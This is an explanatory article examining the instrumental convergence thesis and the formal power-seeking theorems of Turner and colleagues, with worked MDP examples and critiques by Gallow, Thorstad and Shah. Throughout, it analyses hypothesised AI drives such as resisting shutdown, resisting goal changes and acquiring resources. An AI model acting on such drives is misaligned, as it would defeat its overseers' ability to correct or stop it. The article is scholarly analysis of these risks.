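# Instrumental convergence and the form of the reward or utility function

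## What instrumental convergence claims

The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as survival, resources and open options. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach goals, whether a person, a company or a machine. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the best-known versions between 2007 and 2014, both with future artificial intelligence in mind. If the thesis is true, people can predict some of what an advanced AI system will do without knowing its goals. Some of those predictions are alarming, for instance that it will resist shutdown. Later writers tried to turn the thesis into theorems about "most goals", but their results depend surprisingly heavily on what kind of mathematical object they take a goal to be.

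### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki article from the LessWrong forum, uses plane tickets to counter the common misreading that agents who share an instrumental goal must have an urge to pursue it. Almost everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket, but only because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there. Similarly, an agent could seek money or safety without wanting either for its own sake.

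"Means" has a wide sense in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as a means anything that may help bring about an end, including meeting a precondition for it or preventing something that would block it. A means may have only some chance of working. Survival fits this wide sense better than the narrow one, because it is a precondition for most tasks but does not accomplish anything by itself.

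### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation of the paper, gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to get some. If someone altered its goal to include checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. The robot's goal includes neither survival nor computers, and nothing in it counts against hurting people. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later restatement, sorted the drives into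 four groups: self-protection, acquiring resources, using them efficiently, and self-improvement.

The argument assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Omohundro expects advanced systems to work like this because anything else leaves them open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles, and a system able to rewrite itself would remove such a flaw. The strength of this pressure is disputed. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a similar point about incoherent beliefs, but adds that an agent loses little by them if it never meets a clever bookmaker or simply declines to bet.

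Bostrom's paper contains the usual statement of the thesis. He writes that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five such things, most of them with exceptions.

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around later can work towards its goal later.
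- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals: a future self with other goals would not serve the present ones. Bostrom allows that an agent might still change a final goal, for example by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake so that others will trust it.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much of either.
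- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values, though development has costs too.
- Resource acquisition: with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom agreed with Omohundro's underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. For example, most people file a tax return because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to file.

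### Why the final goals count as unknown

A prediction that works for almost any goal is useful only if the goal itself is hard to predict. Bostrom's reason for thinking it is hard to predict is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant planner could in principle care only about calculating the digits of pi. He admits small exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Both versions concern only what is possible, so they don't imply that the goals of real systems are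 drawn at random from all possible goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

### Useful to have, and likely to be pursued

Bostrom claims that certain things would be useful to have for many goals, "implying" that many agents will pursue them. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this inference is a bad one. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be once obtained, the time and resources needed to pursue it, the odds of success and what else the agent could be doing.

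The gap can open for other reasons too. A ticket to San Francisco for $20,000 would get a traveller there, and so beats doing nothing, but it is a poor buy when someone else sells the same journey for $400. With this example GreaterWrong makes the point that a strategy has to beat the best alternative before anyone can call it convergent. And an agent may have other goals that the means would damage. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees that money would serve many of his goals, and says that he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit, and he quotes several later authors who define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. (He adds that arguments for catastrophe need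 something stronger than either, namely pursuit of power to a catastrophic degree.)

Defining "power" as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice makes it true by definition that power is useful to everyone. But as Gallow remarks, birthday candles obtained without sacrifice are useful in the same sense, and no one expects a superintelligence to stockpile them.

Defenders of the inference can reply that resources and technology will be so easy for a superintelligence to obtain that the drawbacks hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already guessing at the agent's desires. This seems right about some drawbacks but too quick about others. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition rests on self-copying space probes, where an agent builds a single probe and gets a large part of the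 reachable universe in return. If the agent values matter and energy only for what it can do with them, this is a good trade whatever its tastes, provided that extra matter and energy would still advance its goal, however slightly, and that nothing in the goal counts against taking them. Those are assumptions about the form of the goal, and examining them requires writing goals down more exactly.

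### Rewards, utilities and a robot with three states

Much of the formal work uses the Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a model of an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the agent adds these numbers up over time. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The discount rate, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay, so that an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total, or return, of

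R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. A terminal state is a state the agent can never leave, and it often represents shutdown.

A hypothetical cleaning robot has three states: Working, Charging and Off. Each step of work drains the battery, so from Working the robot can only go to Charging or Off. From Charging it can stay there or return to Working. Off is terminal. The reward is 1 for each step spent Working, 0 for Charging, and 0.3 for Off, because the owner likes a low electricity bill. The robot starts in Working.

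If the robot alternates between work and charging forever, its return is 1 + 0 + γ² + 0 + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − γ²). If it switches itself off after the first spell of work, its return is 1 + 0.3γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, these returns are about 5.26 and 3.70, so the optimal policy keeps the robot running. With γ = 0.3, they are about 1.10 and 1.13, so the optimal policy switches it off. Survival is therefore an instrumental goal only if the robot is patient enough (γ > 3/7), even though the reward function and environment are the same in both cases.

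Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in many models of this kind, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that a discounted sum of rewards already assumes something fairly specific about what an agent wants. Tarsney instead gives the agent a finite decision tree, whose branches are choices and chance events, and a utility function that can rank the final outcomes in any order.

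### Four choices hidden in "most goals"

Anyone who claims that most goals favour survival must first answer four questions. The robot example alone shows that each question matters.

Utility functions can differ in what they are defined on. Suppose the owner wants the floor cleaned exactly twice. A utility function over histories can express this by giving 1 to every history with exactly two spells of work and 0 to all others. No fixed reward for the Working state can do so, because a positive reward makes a third spell better than none and a negative one makes even the first spell a loss. After the second cleaning, a robot with the owner's goal has no reason to care whether it sits in its charger or switches off. Gallow defines desires on whole worlds, meaning complete ways everything might turn out, rather than on histories of a single robot.

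Instrumental convergence also depends on how an agent's goals treat time and quantity. The robot's discount rate was enough to reverse its choice, and Bostrom attached conditions of this sort to the thesis from the start. His argument for self-preservation concerns goals that extend some way into the future, and his strongest case for cognitive enhancement concerns goals that are "fairly unbounded". But he thought that even an agent with a modest goal could expand without limit. An expected-utility maximiser whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck that it had made 32, provided that checking sacrificed nothing that mattered to its goal and no other action had higher expected utility. He also thought that expansion could continue despite discounting, since an agent that discounts the resources it would gain from a probe launched in the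 far future also discounts the resources needed to launch it.

Claims about "most" goals also depend on how possible goals are weighted, which is less obvious because "most" sounds like a simple count. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each act, so "most" has no meaning until someone puts a probability distribution, or some other measure, on the space of goals. Tarsney represents ignorance by a symmetric distribution, in which swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves a goal exactly as likely as before. The GreaterWrong claim is about goals with short descriptions, which is a different measure and may give a different answer. If the measure puts nearly all its weight on reward functions that rate Off above everything else, then switching itself off is the robot's best action under most goals, so weighted. Turner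 and colleagues accept that the probability of an action's being optimal varies with the distribution, and their theorem is meant to hold despite that variation.

Finally, a claim of instrumental convergence must specify which decision the agent faces, because the result depends on it. If the robot cannot return from Charging to Working, even its most patient version does better to switch itself off, since it would otherwise stay in the charger forever at a reward of 0. In Gallow's example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of resources, because getting them would delay the delivery. Bostrom's thesis refers to "a wide range of situations", but Gallow sees a natural way to spread probabilities only over desires, not over decisions, and therefore stipulates a decision and asks what a random agent would do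 in it. Tarsney finds the same dependence in the earlier theorems, one of which assumes a world divided into separate regions, with fixed rules for how resources spent in one period produce resources in the next.

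## Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Because so much depends on the decision the agent faces, it makes sense to hold that decision fixed and vary only the goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., final version NeurIPS 2021) does this. It starts with an MDP that has states, actions and transitions but no reward function, and examines which actions would be optimal for most of the reward functions that could complete it. The central proof is short and involves little more than swapping labels, but some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion from it than it supports.

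### A world with eight states

The paper's running example has eight states. The agent begins in Start, where it can go left, go right, or switch itself off, which puts it in the terminal state Off. Going left leads to an entrance, L0, and from there to L1 or L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely or cross to L2, but from L2 it must return to L1 on the next step. The right side has the same layout, with R0, R1 and R2, except that the agent can also stay in R2. After leaving Start, the agent can never return to it or cross from one side to the other.

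To compare the two sides without knowing the rewards, Turner and colleagues use visit distributions. A visit distribution is a list with one number per state, namely how often the agent will be in that state if it follows a given policy, where a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit:

visits to x = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in x at step t)

The agent's return is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. So the set of visit distributions available from a state covers everything the agent could do from there, and the reward function only determines which distribution is best. These are the distributions available from Off, L1 and R1 when γ = 0.5.

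| Agent starts in | What it does from then on | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|
| Off | stays | Off 2 |
| L1 | stays | L1 2 |
| L1 | alternates between L1 and L2 | L1 1.33, L2 0.67 |
| R1 | stays | R1 2 |
| R1 | alternates between R1 and R2 | R1 1.33, R2 0.67 |
| R1 | moves to R2 and stays | R1 1, R2 1 |

Write R for L in the two rows that start in L1, and they turn into two of the three rows that start in R1. In the paper's terms, R1's set of visit distributions contains a copy of L1's, and has one left over. (Alternating on the right is never the only best plan. If R2 pays more than R1 the agent should stay there, and if it pays less the agent should not go. Turner and colleagues call such a plan dominated, and their theorems can ignore it. On the left, alternating is sometimes uniquely best, because the agent has no other way to keep coming back to L2.)

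### POWER

The agent seems better placed in R1 than in L1, and better placed in L1 than in Off. Turner and colleagues make this precise by treating power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the best return the agent can get from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front is there because the discounted weights of all the later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Dividing by that total leaves a weighted average reward per step.

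Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.5. In Off, the agent receives the same reward forever, which is 0.50 on average. From R1, it can choose whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward and stay there. The higher of two uniform draws is 2/3 on average, so R1 has a POWER of 0.67. From L1, the agent can also choose the better of two states for its next step, but it must return to L1 immediately after visiting L2. It is therefore in L1 on every even step, so its reward averages 2/3 on odd steps but only 1/2 on even steps. At this discount rate, odd steps receive two thirds of the total weight, so L1 has a POWER of 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.61.

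The figures for Off and R1 are the same at every discount rate. L1's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from nearly 0.67 for an agent that cares only about the next step to 0.58 for one that does not discount.

An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, tracks how many different observations an agent can bring about a fixed number of steps ahead. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of steps, and they give an environment where the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. POWER uses a discount rate, γ, instead of a fixed number of steps.

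But POWER, like any claim about "most goals", depends on how reward functions are weighted, and the three figures above assume uniform draws. Turner and colleagues therefore need a comparison between left and right that does not depend on choosing a particular distribution.

### The swapping argument

For any reward function under which going left is strictly better than going right, we can construct another by swapping the rewards of L0 and R0, L1 and R1, and L2 and R2, and leaving those of Start and Off unchanged. Suppose the best return under the original function is 5 on the left and 3 on the right.

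After the swap, the agent can get at least 5 on the right, because it can do everything there that it could do on the left. It can get at most 3 on the left, because the left allows only part of what the right allows. Going right is therefore strictly better under the new reward function. The off state keeps its reward, so if going left beat switching off before the swap, going right beats it now. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so two different functions that favour left can't turn into the same function. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right.

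Turner and colleagues count reward functions within orbits because infinitely many reward functions favour each act, as Gallow points out for desires, and comparing two infinite sets would not show much. The orbit of a reward function is the set of functions that result from reshuffling which states get which rewards. With eight states, an orbit contains at most 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 functions. A swap always gives a function in the same orbit, so within each orbit at least as many functions favour right as favour left.

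In the relation ≥most, "most" means only "at least as many". For example, eight functions give a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to all the others, and together they make up one orbit. The function that rewards Off favours switching off. Three functions favour going left and three favour going right. The one that rewards Start is indifferent, since the agent has already collected its only reward. Left and right tie at three each, which satisfies the theorem.

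Right comes out ahead of left in some other orbits, such as the 28 functions that give 1 to exactly two states and 0 to the rest. With γ = 0.5, going right is the only best action for 9 of them, going left for 6, and switching off for 7, while left and right tie for the remaining 6. In right's three extra cases, the two rewarded states are L2 and a state on the right. The agent needs two steps to reach L2 and can't stay there, so it earns less from L2 than from any state on the right. When Turner and colleagues say that right has "strictly more" options, they mean that right is best for at least as many functions as left in every orbit, and for more in some.

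The same argument works for probability distributions over reward functions, whose orbits come from the same reshuffling. The probability that an action is optimal varies with the distribution, but for any distribution, at least half of its reshuffled versions make right at least as likely to be optimal as left. A distribution that treats all states alike, such as the uniform draws above, is the only member of its orbit, so right is at least as likely to be optimal as left under that distribution itself. The theorem gives no reason to reject a distribution that favours left, and implies only that a reshuffled version of it favours right.

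### Longer journeys and final destinations

Proposition 6.9 generalises the comparison between left and right. Suppose two actions, a and b, are available in the same state, and the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after b, obtained only by swapping states in pairs. If the agent cannot return to its present state after b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most distributions over reward functions. If the agent can reach the states behind a and b only by taking a or b (or an action with identical effects), then a is optimal at least as often as b, again counting within orbits. Without that second condition, a third action might also lead to some of those states, and swapping their rewards would change that action's value.

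A considerable strength of the proposition is that it applies at every discount rate. It does so because it requires the two sides to match step for step, but Turner and colleagues call the required symmetries hard to satisfy. For example, an extra step of corridor on the right-hand side of the eight-state world would break the match. The agent would reach R1 and R2 a step later, so the discounted visits would no longer line up, even though the right would still offer just as many places to end up.

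Theorem 6.13 doesn't depend on timing. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future, the limiting case γ = 1. The states such an agent passes through on the way don't affect this average, which depends only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. From Start there are six of these long-run patterns. The agent can spend all its time in Off, L1, R1 or R2, or divide it equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and no pattern outside the two sets that could be uniquely best shares a state with any pattern in them. Then, in each orbit, ending up in the larger set is average-optimal for at least as many members as ending up in the smaller one.

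Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay. If the agent can be certain of reaching that state, and also of reaching another state in which it can stay, then most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere else. The reverse claim fails if there is a third such state. If a robot can stop in the middle of a room, the corollary implies that it will tend not to settle on that exact spot, although it may well cross it. Shutdown is different because an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so an agent that tends not to end up in Off must tend not to enter it.

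In the eight-state world it is possible to work out how large the tendency is. If the rewards are uniform draws and the agent maximises average reward, going right is optimal in about 47% of cases, going left in about 29%, and switching off in about 24%. The agent can settle in four states, and Off is one of them, so its share is close to a quarter. (It falls slightly short because alternating between L1 and L2 is occasionally best of all.)

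The 2021 theorems guarantee only "at least half", and Turner and colleagues left it open whether more symmetries would give a larger majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) reports that they do, and raises the bound to three quarters for a toy environment of this kind. The same reasoning applies to the eight states. If a reward function makes switching off strictly best, swapping the reward of Off with that of L1, R1 or R2 gives a function that favours staying on. A different state comes out ahead after each swap, so each function that favours shutdown has three distinct counterparts that favour staying on. The majority would grow with many more places to settle, and the follow-up paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die at once.

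However, the results show only that most reward functions favour keeping options open. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the 2021 result as a proof that, for rewards drawn uniformly at random, the optimal policy "almost surely" avoids shutdown, which in probability theory means with probability 1. This is too strong, because the eight-state world meets the conditions of Corollary 6.14 and nearly a quarter of its reward functions favour shutdown under uniform draws. The results also compare options in pairs, so rankings of three or more need caution. The members of an orbit that put left above Off need not be the same ones that put right above left.

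### Pac-Man

In the paper's best-known application, Turner and colleagues keep Pac-Man's rules of movement but discard its score, so a reward function can assign any number to any configuration of the screen. A ghost stands just to the left of the player. If the player goes left, it dies and the game-over screen appears, which is a terminal state. The other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns that the player can't reach by going left. By Corollary 6.14, most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

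The corollary shows only that optimal players tend to avoid dying immediately, which is weaker than a tendency to survive. The game-over screen shows the final positions of everything in the maze, so each way of dying leads to a different terminal state, and many of the other states in which a game can end are also deaths. Suppose that a reward function gives its highest reward to the screen on which Pac-Man lies dead in the top right-hand corner. The optimal player dodges this ghost, goes to the corner and dies there. It is among the majority that avoid going left, even though it is rewarded most for dying.

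The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the ways of being dead or switched off. In the eight-state world, fewer reward functions favour shutdown because it is a single state. Thorstad bases an objection on this. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, and most reward functions then favour entering that network.

The same issue arises for a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies will tend not to break the vase immediately, because a robot that leaves it intact can still break it later, but a robot that breaks it can't restore it. The word "immediately" matters, because there is no majority of reward functions for which the robot should keep the vase intact forever. If we swap the reward of every state that has an intact vase with that of the matching state that has a broken one, each function that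 gives more reward for an intact vase becomes one that gives more for a broken one. So of the functions that reward the two differently, half lead the robot to break the vase eventually, and the tendency comes from those in that half for which it is optimal to wait first.

The Pac-Man result also needs the game to be fairly predictable, because Corollary 6.14 requires states that the agent can reach with certainty. If the ghosts moved at random, no strategy could guarantee a particular final screen many moves in advance, and the corollary would not apply. Most reward functions might still favour dodging the ghost, but proving this would take a different argument. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty and hope that later work will replace exact copies with approximate ones.

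### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not always seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal returns. Turner and colleagues show this with a counterexample in which the agent can go north or north-east. Going north keeps three final states within reach and leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the expected maximum of three uniform draws. Going north-east leaves only two of those final states within reach and a POWER of 2/3. Yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. This is because the agent can reach the best final state by going north-east two times out of three, and going north first would only delay its arrival.

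They explain the discrepancy by noting that POWER is roughly the mean of the best return, while the probability of being optimal is more like a median. An option that is very valuable for a few goals raises the mean, but most goals have no use for it.

An agent can tend to give up options and still tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose it starts in the first of five rooms in a corridor, where the fifth room is shutdown. It can stay in any room forever or move on to the next, but it can't go back. Each room's reward is drawn from the same uniform distribution, and the agent maximises average reward. Staying in the first room keeps all five rooms available and so counts as seeking more POWER. But the best room lies further along with probability 4/5, so most reward functions favour moving on. The same is true in the second and third rooms. Only one reward function in five takes the agent all the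 way to shutdown, as one would expect from Corollary 6.14.

In both examples, the problem is that the two actions lead to overlapping sets of destinations. If two actions instead lead to entirely separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends both to be average-optimal and to offer more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. Shutdown always creates one, because an agent that is off can no longer reach anything else. The argument that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown is therefore stronger than the argument that they favour keeping every option open.

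### What the theorems leave out

All the results are about MDPs with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows what state it is in, unlike in most real tasks. The rewards attach to states, so the results don't cover utility functions over whole histories. An action that leads to strictly more POWER for a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1) also does so at discount rates close enough to 1, but Turner and colleagues do not prove the corresponding claim about which actions are likely to be optimal.

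They also assume that the agent acts optimally, which can lead to odd conclusions about power. For example, there is a policy under which a given person buys the winning lottery ticket, but we would not normally say that this person has the power to win the lottery. An appendix to the paper illustrates this problem with an environment that has 10^(10^10) actions. One branch offers two outcomes, each produced by half of the actions. The other branch offers three, but two of them each require one specific action, which an agent that learns by trial and error would practically never find. POWER is typically higher on the branch with three outcomes, although a real agent would have more control on the branch with two. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the policies that the agent knows how to find. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*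 (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that every member of an orbit counts equally. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, and they grant that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to pick out the members that do not reward harmful power-seeking. This may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and swapping labels cannot support it. A typical reshuffling of Pac-Man's score would reward the player for reaching a random set of unrelated screens. No designer would choose such a function, and it is not obvious why the behaviour that is optimal under such functions should be a guide to what is optimal under the functions designers do choose.

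None of the theorems is about resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. They call this an extrapolation, and Thorstad points out that they offer no extended argument for it. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems fall well short of the conjecture, because POWER measures how well placed an agent is to reach its own goals, whatever they are. Thorstad observes that an agent could seek the best possible position from which to save the whales. A proof of the conjecture would have to include other agents in the environment and show that taking their resources leaves the agent with more options even after they respond.

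## Goals about reward signals, states and whole histories

In the 2021 theorems, reward depends on the state. An agent could instead care about its whole history of observations, its actions, or the reward signal itself. Some of these goals give much stronger reason than others to expect the agent to avoid shutdown.

Suppose an agent acts for ten steps. At step one it either switches itself off or stays on. At each of the nine later steps it presses one of two buttons, marked 0 and 1. While the agent is on, a screen shows which button it just pressed. Once it is off, its presses have no effect and the screen stays blank. (Formal models often let an agent keep "acting" after shutdown so that the same actions are available in every state.) We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw the value of each thing it might care about independently from one continuous distribution. Ties therefore have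 probability zero. How likely is it that switching off is optimal?

### One switch and four answers

Suppose rewards attach to states, as in an MDP, and the agent maximises its average reward in the long run. Three states matter: a screen showing 0, a screen showing 1, and Off. An agent that stays on does best by choosing the screen with the higher reward and keeping it there, because any mixture of the two gives an average in between. Switching off is therefore optimal only if Off has the highest of the three randomly drawn rewards, which happens one time in three.

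Now suppose utility depends on the agent's observation history, the complete sequence of what it sees. An agent that switches off can see only one sequence, nine blank screens. An agent that stays on can produce any of the 2⁹ = 512 sequences of nine 0s and 1s. All 513 histories are equally likely to have the highest utility, so the chance that switching off is optimal falls to 1/513, or about 0.2%.

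A utility function can also be defined over action-observation histories, which include the agent's actions. This changes nothing for an agent that stays on, since the screen already shows every press. But if the history keeps recording presses after shutdown, there are 512 histories in which the agent is off, one for each sequence of useless presses, and the agent may prefer one of them to the others. These make up half of the 1,024 possible histories, so the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is 1/2. If the history stops recording presses at shutdown, there is only one history in which the agent is off, and the chance returns to 1/513.

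| What the values attach to | Candidates for best after switching off | Candidates for best after staying on | Chance that switching off is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, with long-run average reward | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 512 | 1/513 |
| Actions and observations, presses recorded after shutdown | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |
| Actions and observations, presses not recorded after shutdown | 1 | 512 | 1/513 |

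In each row, if switching off leads to k candidates and staying on leads to n, the chance is k/(k + n). The switch, the buttons and the agent's abilities are the same in every row. The rows differ even more with 49 later steps instead of nine. The first and third figures stay at 1/3 and 1/2, while the other two fall to about one in 563 trillion.

The choice between the last two rows may look like bookkeeping, but it has a rough counterpart in reality. A robot without power does nothing, so it seems natural to stop recording its actions. A prisoner in an empty cell still does things, and might well care which, even though none of them makes any difference to what the prisoner sees. (Gallow's distinction between "small world" and "grand world" decisions likewise concerns how finely one divides up outcomes.)

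### Outside Markov decision processes

Turner found that the theorems also apply outside MDPs. They hold whenever an agent compares finite sets of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes, and maximises expected utility. The agent doesn't need to know the state of the world, and its utility function can be defined over whole observation histories.

His illustration is a larger version of the on/off example. An agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at step one, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can choose freely among 10,000 pixels at each of the remaining 49 steps, so it can bring about 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories. The swapping argument from the eight-state world applies again, but each function that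 favours dying now has 10¹⁹⁶ counterparts that favour surviving (one for each of these histories) instead of three. So for every utility function, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 reshuffled versions make surviving at least as good as dying.

The argument also works if the agent loses only part of its control. If flipping the first pixel leaves it able to affect only two pixels, it can still bring about 2⁴⁹ histories, but the histories available with full control contain more than 10¹⁸⁰ separate copies of that set. Keeping control is therefore better under nearly all reshuffled utility functions.

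Rewards on states give much weaker results in the same environment. Turner shrinks the image to 2 × 2 pixels and treats the last screen as a terminal state. A surviving agent can then settle on any of 16 images and a dead one on a single image, so at least 16/17 of the reshuffled reward functions favour surviving. With utility over observation histories, the same small image gives a surviving agent about 10²⁹ histories for every one available to a dead agent. Adding up rewards over time severely restricts the goals an agent can have, because the long-run average reward depends only on where the agent ends up, and there are far fewer places to end up than ways of getting there. Turner suggests that giving a very powerful agent a random utility function over observation histories may be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function.

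The tendency disappears when histories include actions. If the history records every action, including those of a dead agent, then as many histories follow the first flip as the second. Swapping the two sets of histories turns each utility function that favours one flip into a function that favours the other, so equally many functions favour each flip. Turner remarks that optimal behaviour under random goals of this kind will tend to look like random twitching. The best sequence of actions is best only because it happens to be assigned the highest utility.

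The tendency arises, then, because death makes many different courses of action look the same. Turner notes that it disappears again if the agent sees the complete state of the world and no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, because goals about observations then behave like goals about actions. The same would be true of an agent whose camera kept showing its past actions after "death".

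The even split also requires the same number of actions to be available everywhere, which is often false. In chess, for example, the number of legal moves varies between positions. When two chess engines score positions at random, the one that searches deeper still tends to win, and it chooses moves that give its pieces more mobility. This is called the Beal effect. It occurs because the highest random score is more likely to lie on a branch that ends in more positions, and the player has more legal moves on such branches. The effect would remain if the random scores were attached to sequences of moves instead of positions, because a player with few legal moves has fewer sequences to choose from.

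Chance complicates all of this. Where actions have random effects, each one leads to a lottery over histories, and the swaps may fail. Suppose everything the agent can do on one side gives it an even chance of two histories, while everything it can do on the other gives it an even chance of three. No relabelling turns the first kind of lottery into the second, so the theorem has nothing to compare. (Turner also came to think that these results, though correct, have little practical relevance, because a reward function used in training need not be what the trained system wants.)

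### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

Omohundro expected advanced systems to maximise expected utility because anything else would leave them open to exploitation, like the traveller who keeps paying to go round in circles. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that such coherence arguments cannot show that an AI will have goals in the ordinary sense. Take any agent at all, and define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

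U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects 1 at every step, the most possible, so it maximises utility. A robot that twitches at random also maximises utility in this sense, as does one that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither has any use for money or computers, and nobody can exploit the twitching robot because it isn't trying to keep anything.

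The construction needs a small repair if the agent can die. Otherwise, a robot might gain by departing from its usual twitches once, in order to survive and collect many more points for twitching correctly later. The function must therefore give no points after the first departure. The repair shows how a robot that tries to maximise the number of correct twitches over its lifetime differs from one that merely twitches. Only the first has good reason to avoid breaking down, and perhaps to gather spare parts, although an observer can describe both as maximisers.

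Shah supports the point with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Most of the axioms concern gambles. In a world without chance, they require little more than a consistent ranking, so an agent that chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C. Yet the argument that AI is dangerous is supposed to work in a predictable world too, and it would be strange if catastrophe followed from a consistent ranking alone. Shah still thinks people may well build AI systems that have goals, but this is a claim about people and their methods and does not follow from the theorem.

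This argument concerns what is optimal under some utility function, whereas Turner's concerns what is optimal under most of them. Even with rewards on states, some functions make switching off optimal. The domain affects how unusual such functions are and which other behaviours the agent can have. With rewards on states, an agent that maximises average reward will not alternate between 0 and 1 unless the two screens give exactly the same reward. With utility over action-observation histories, any given sequence is uniquely best under some function. Shah's utility function is defined over these histories, and Turner found no instrumental convergence for goals of this kind.

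The best-known reply is *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021). Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour much less likely. Grace also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually prefers, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit its actions.

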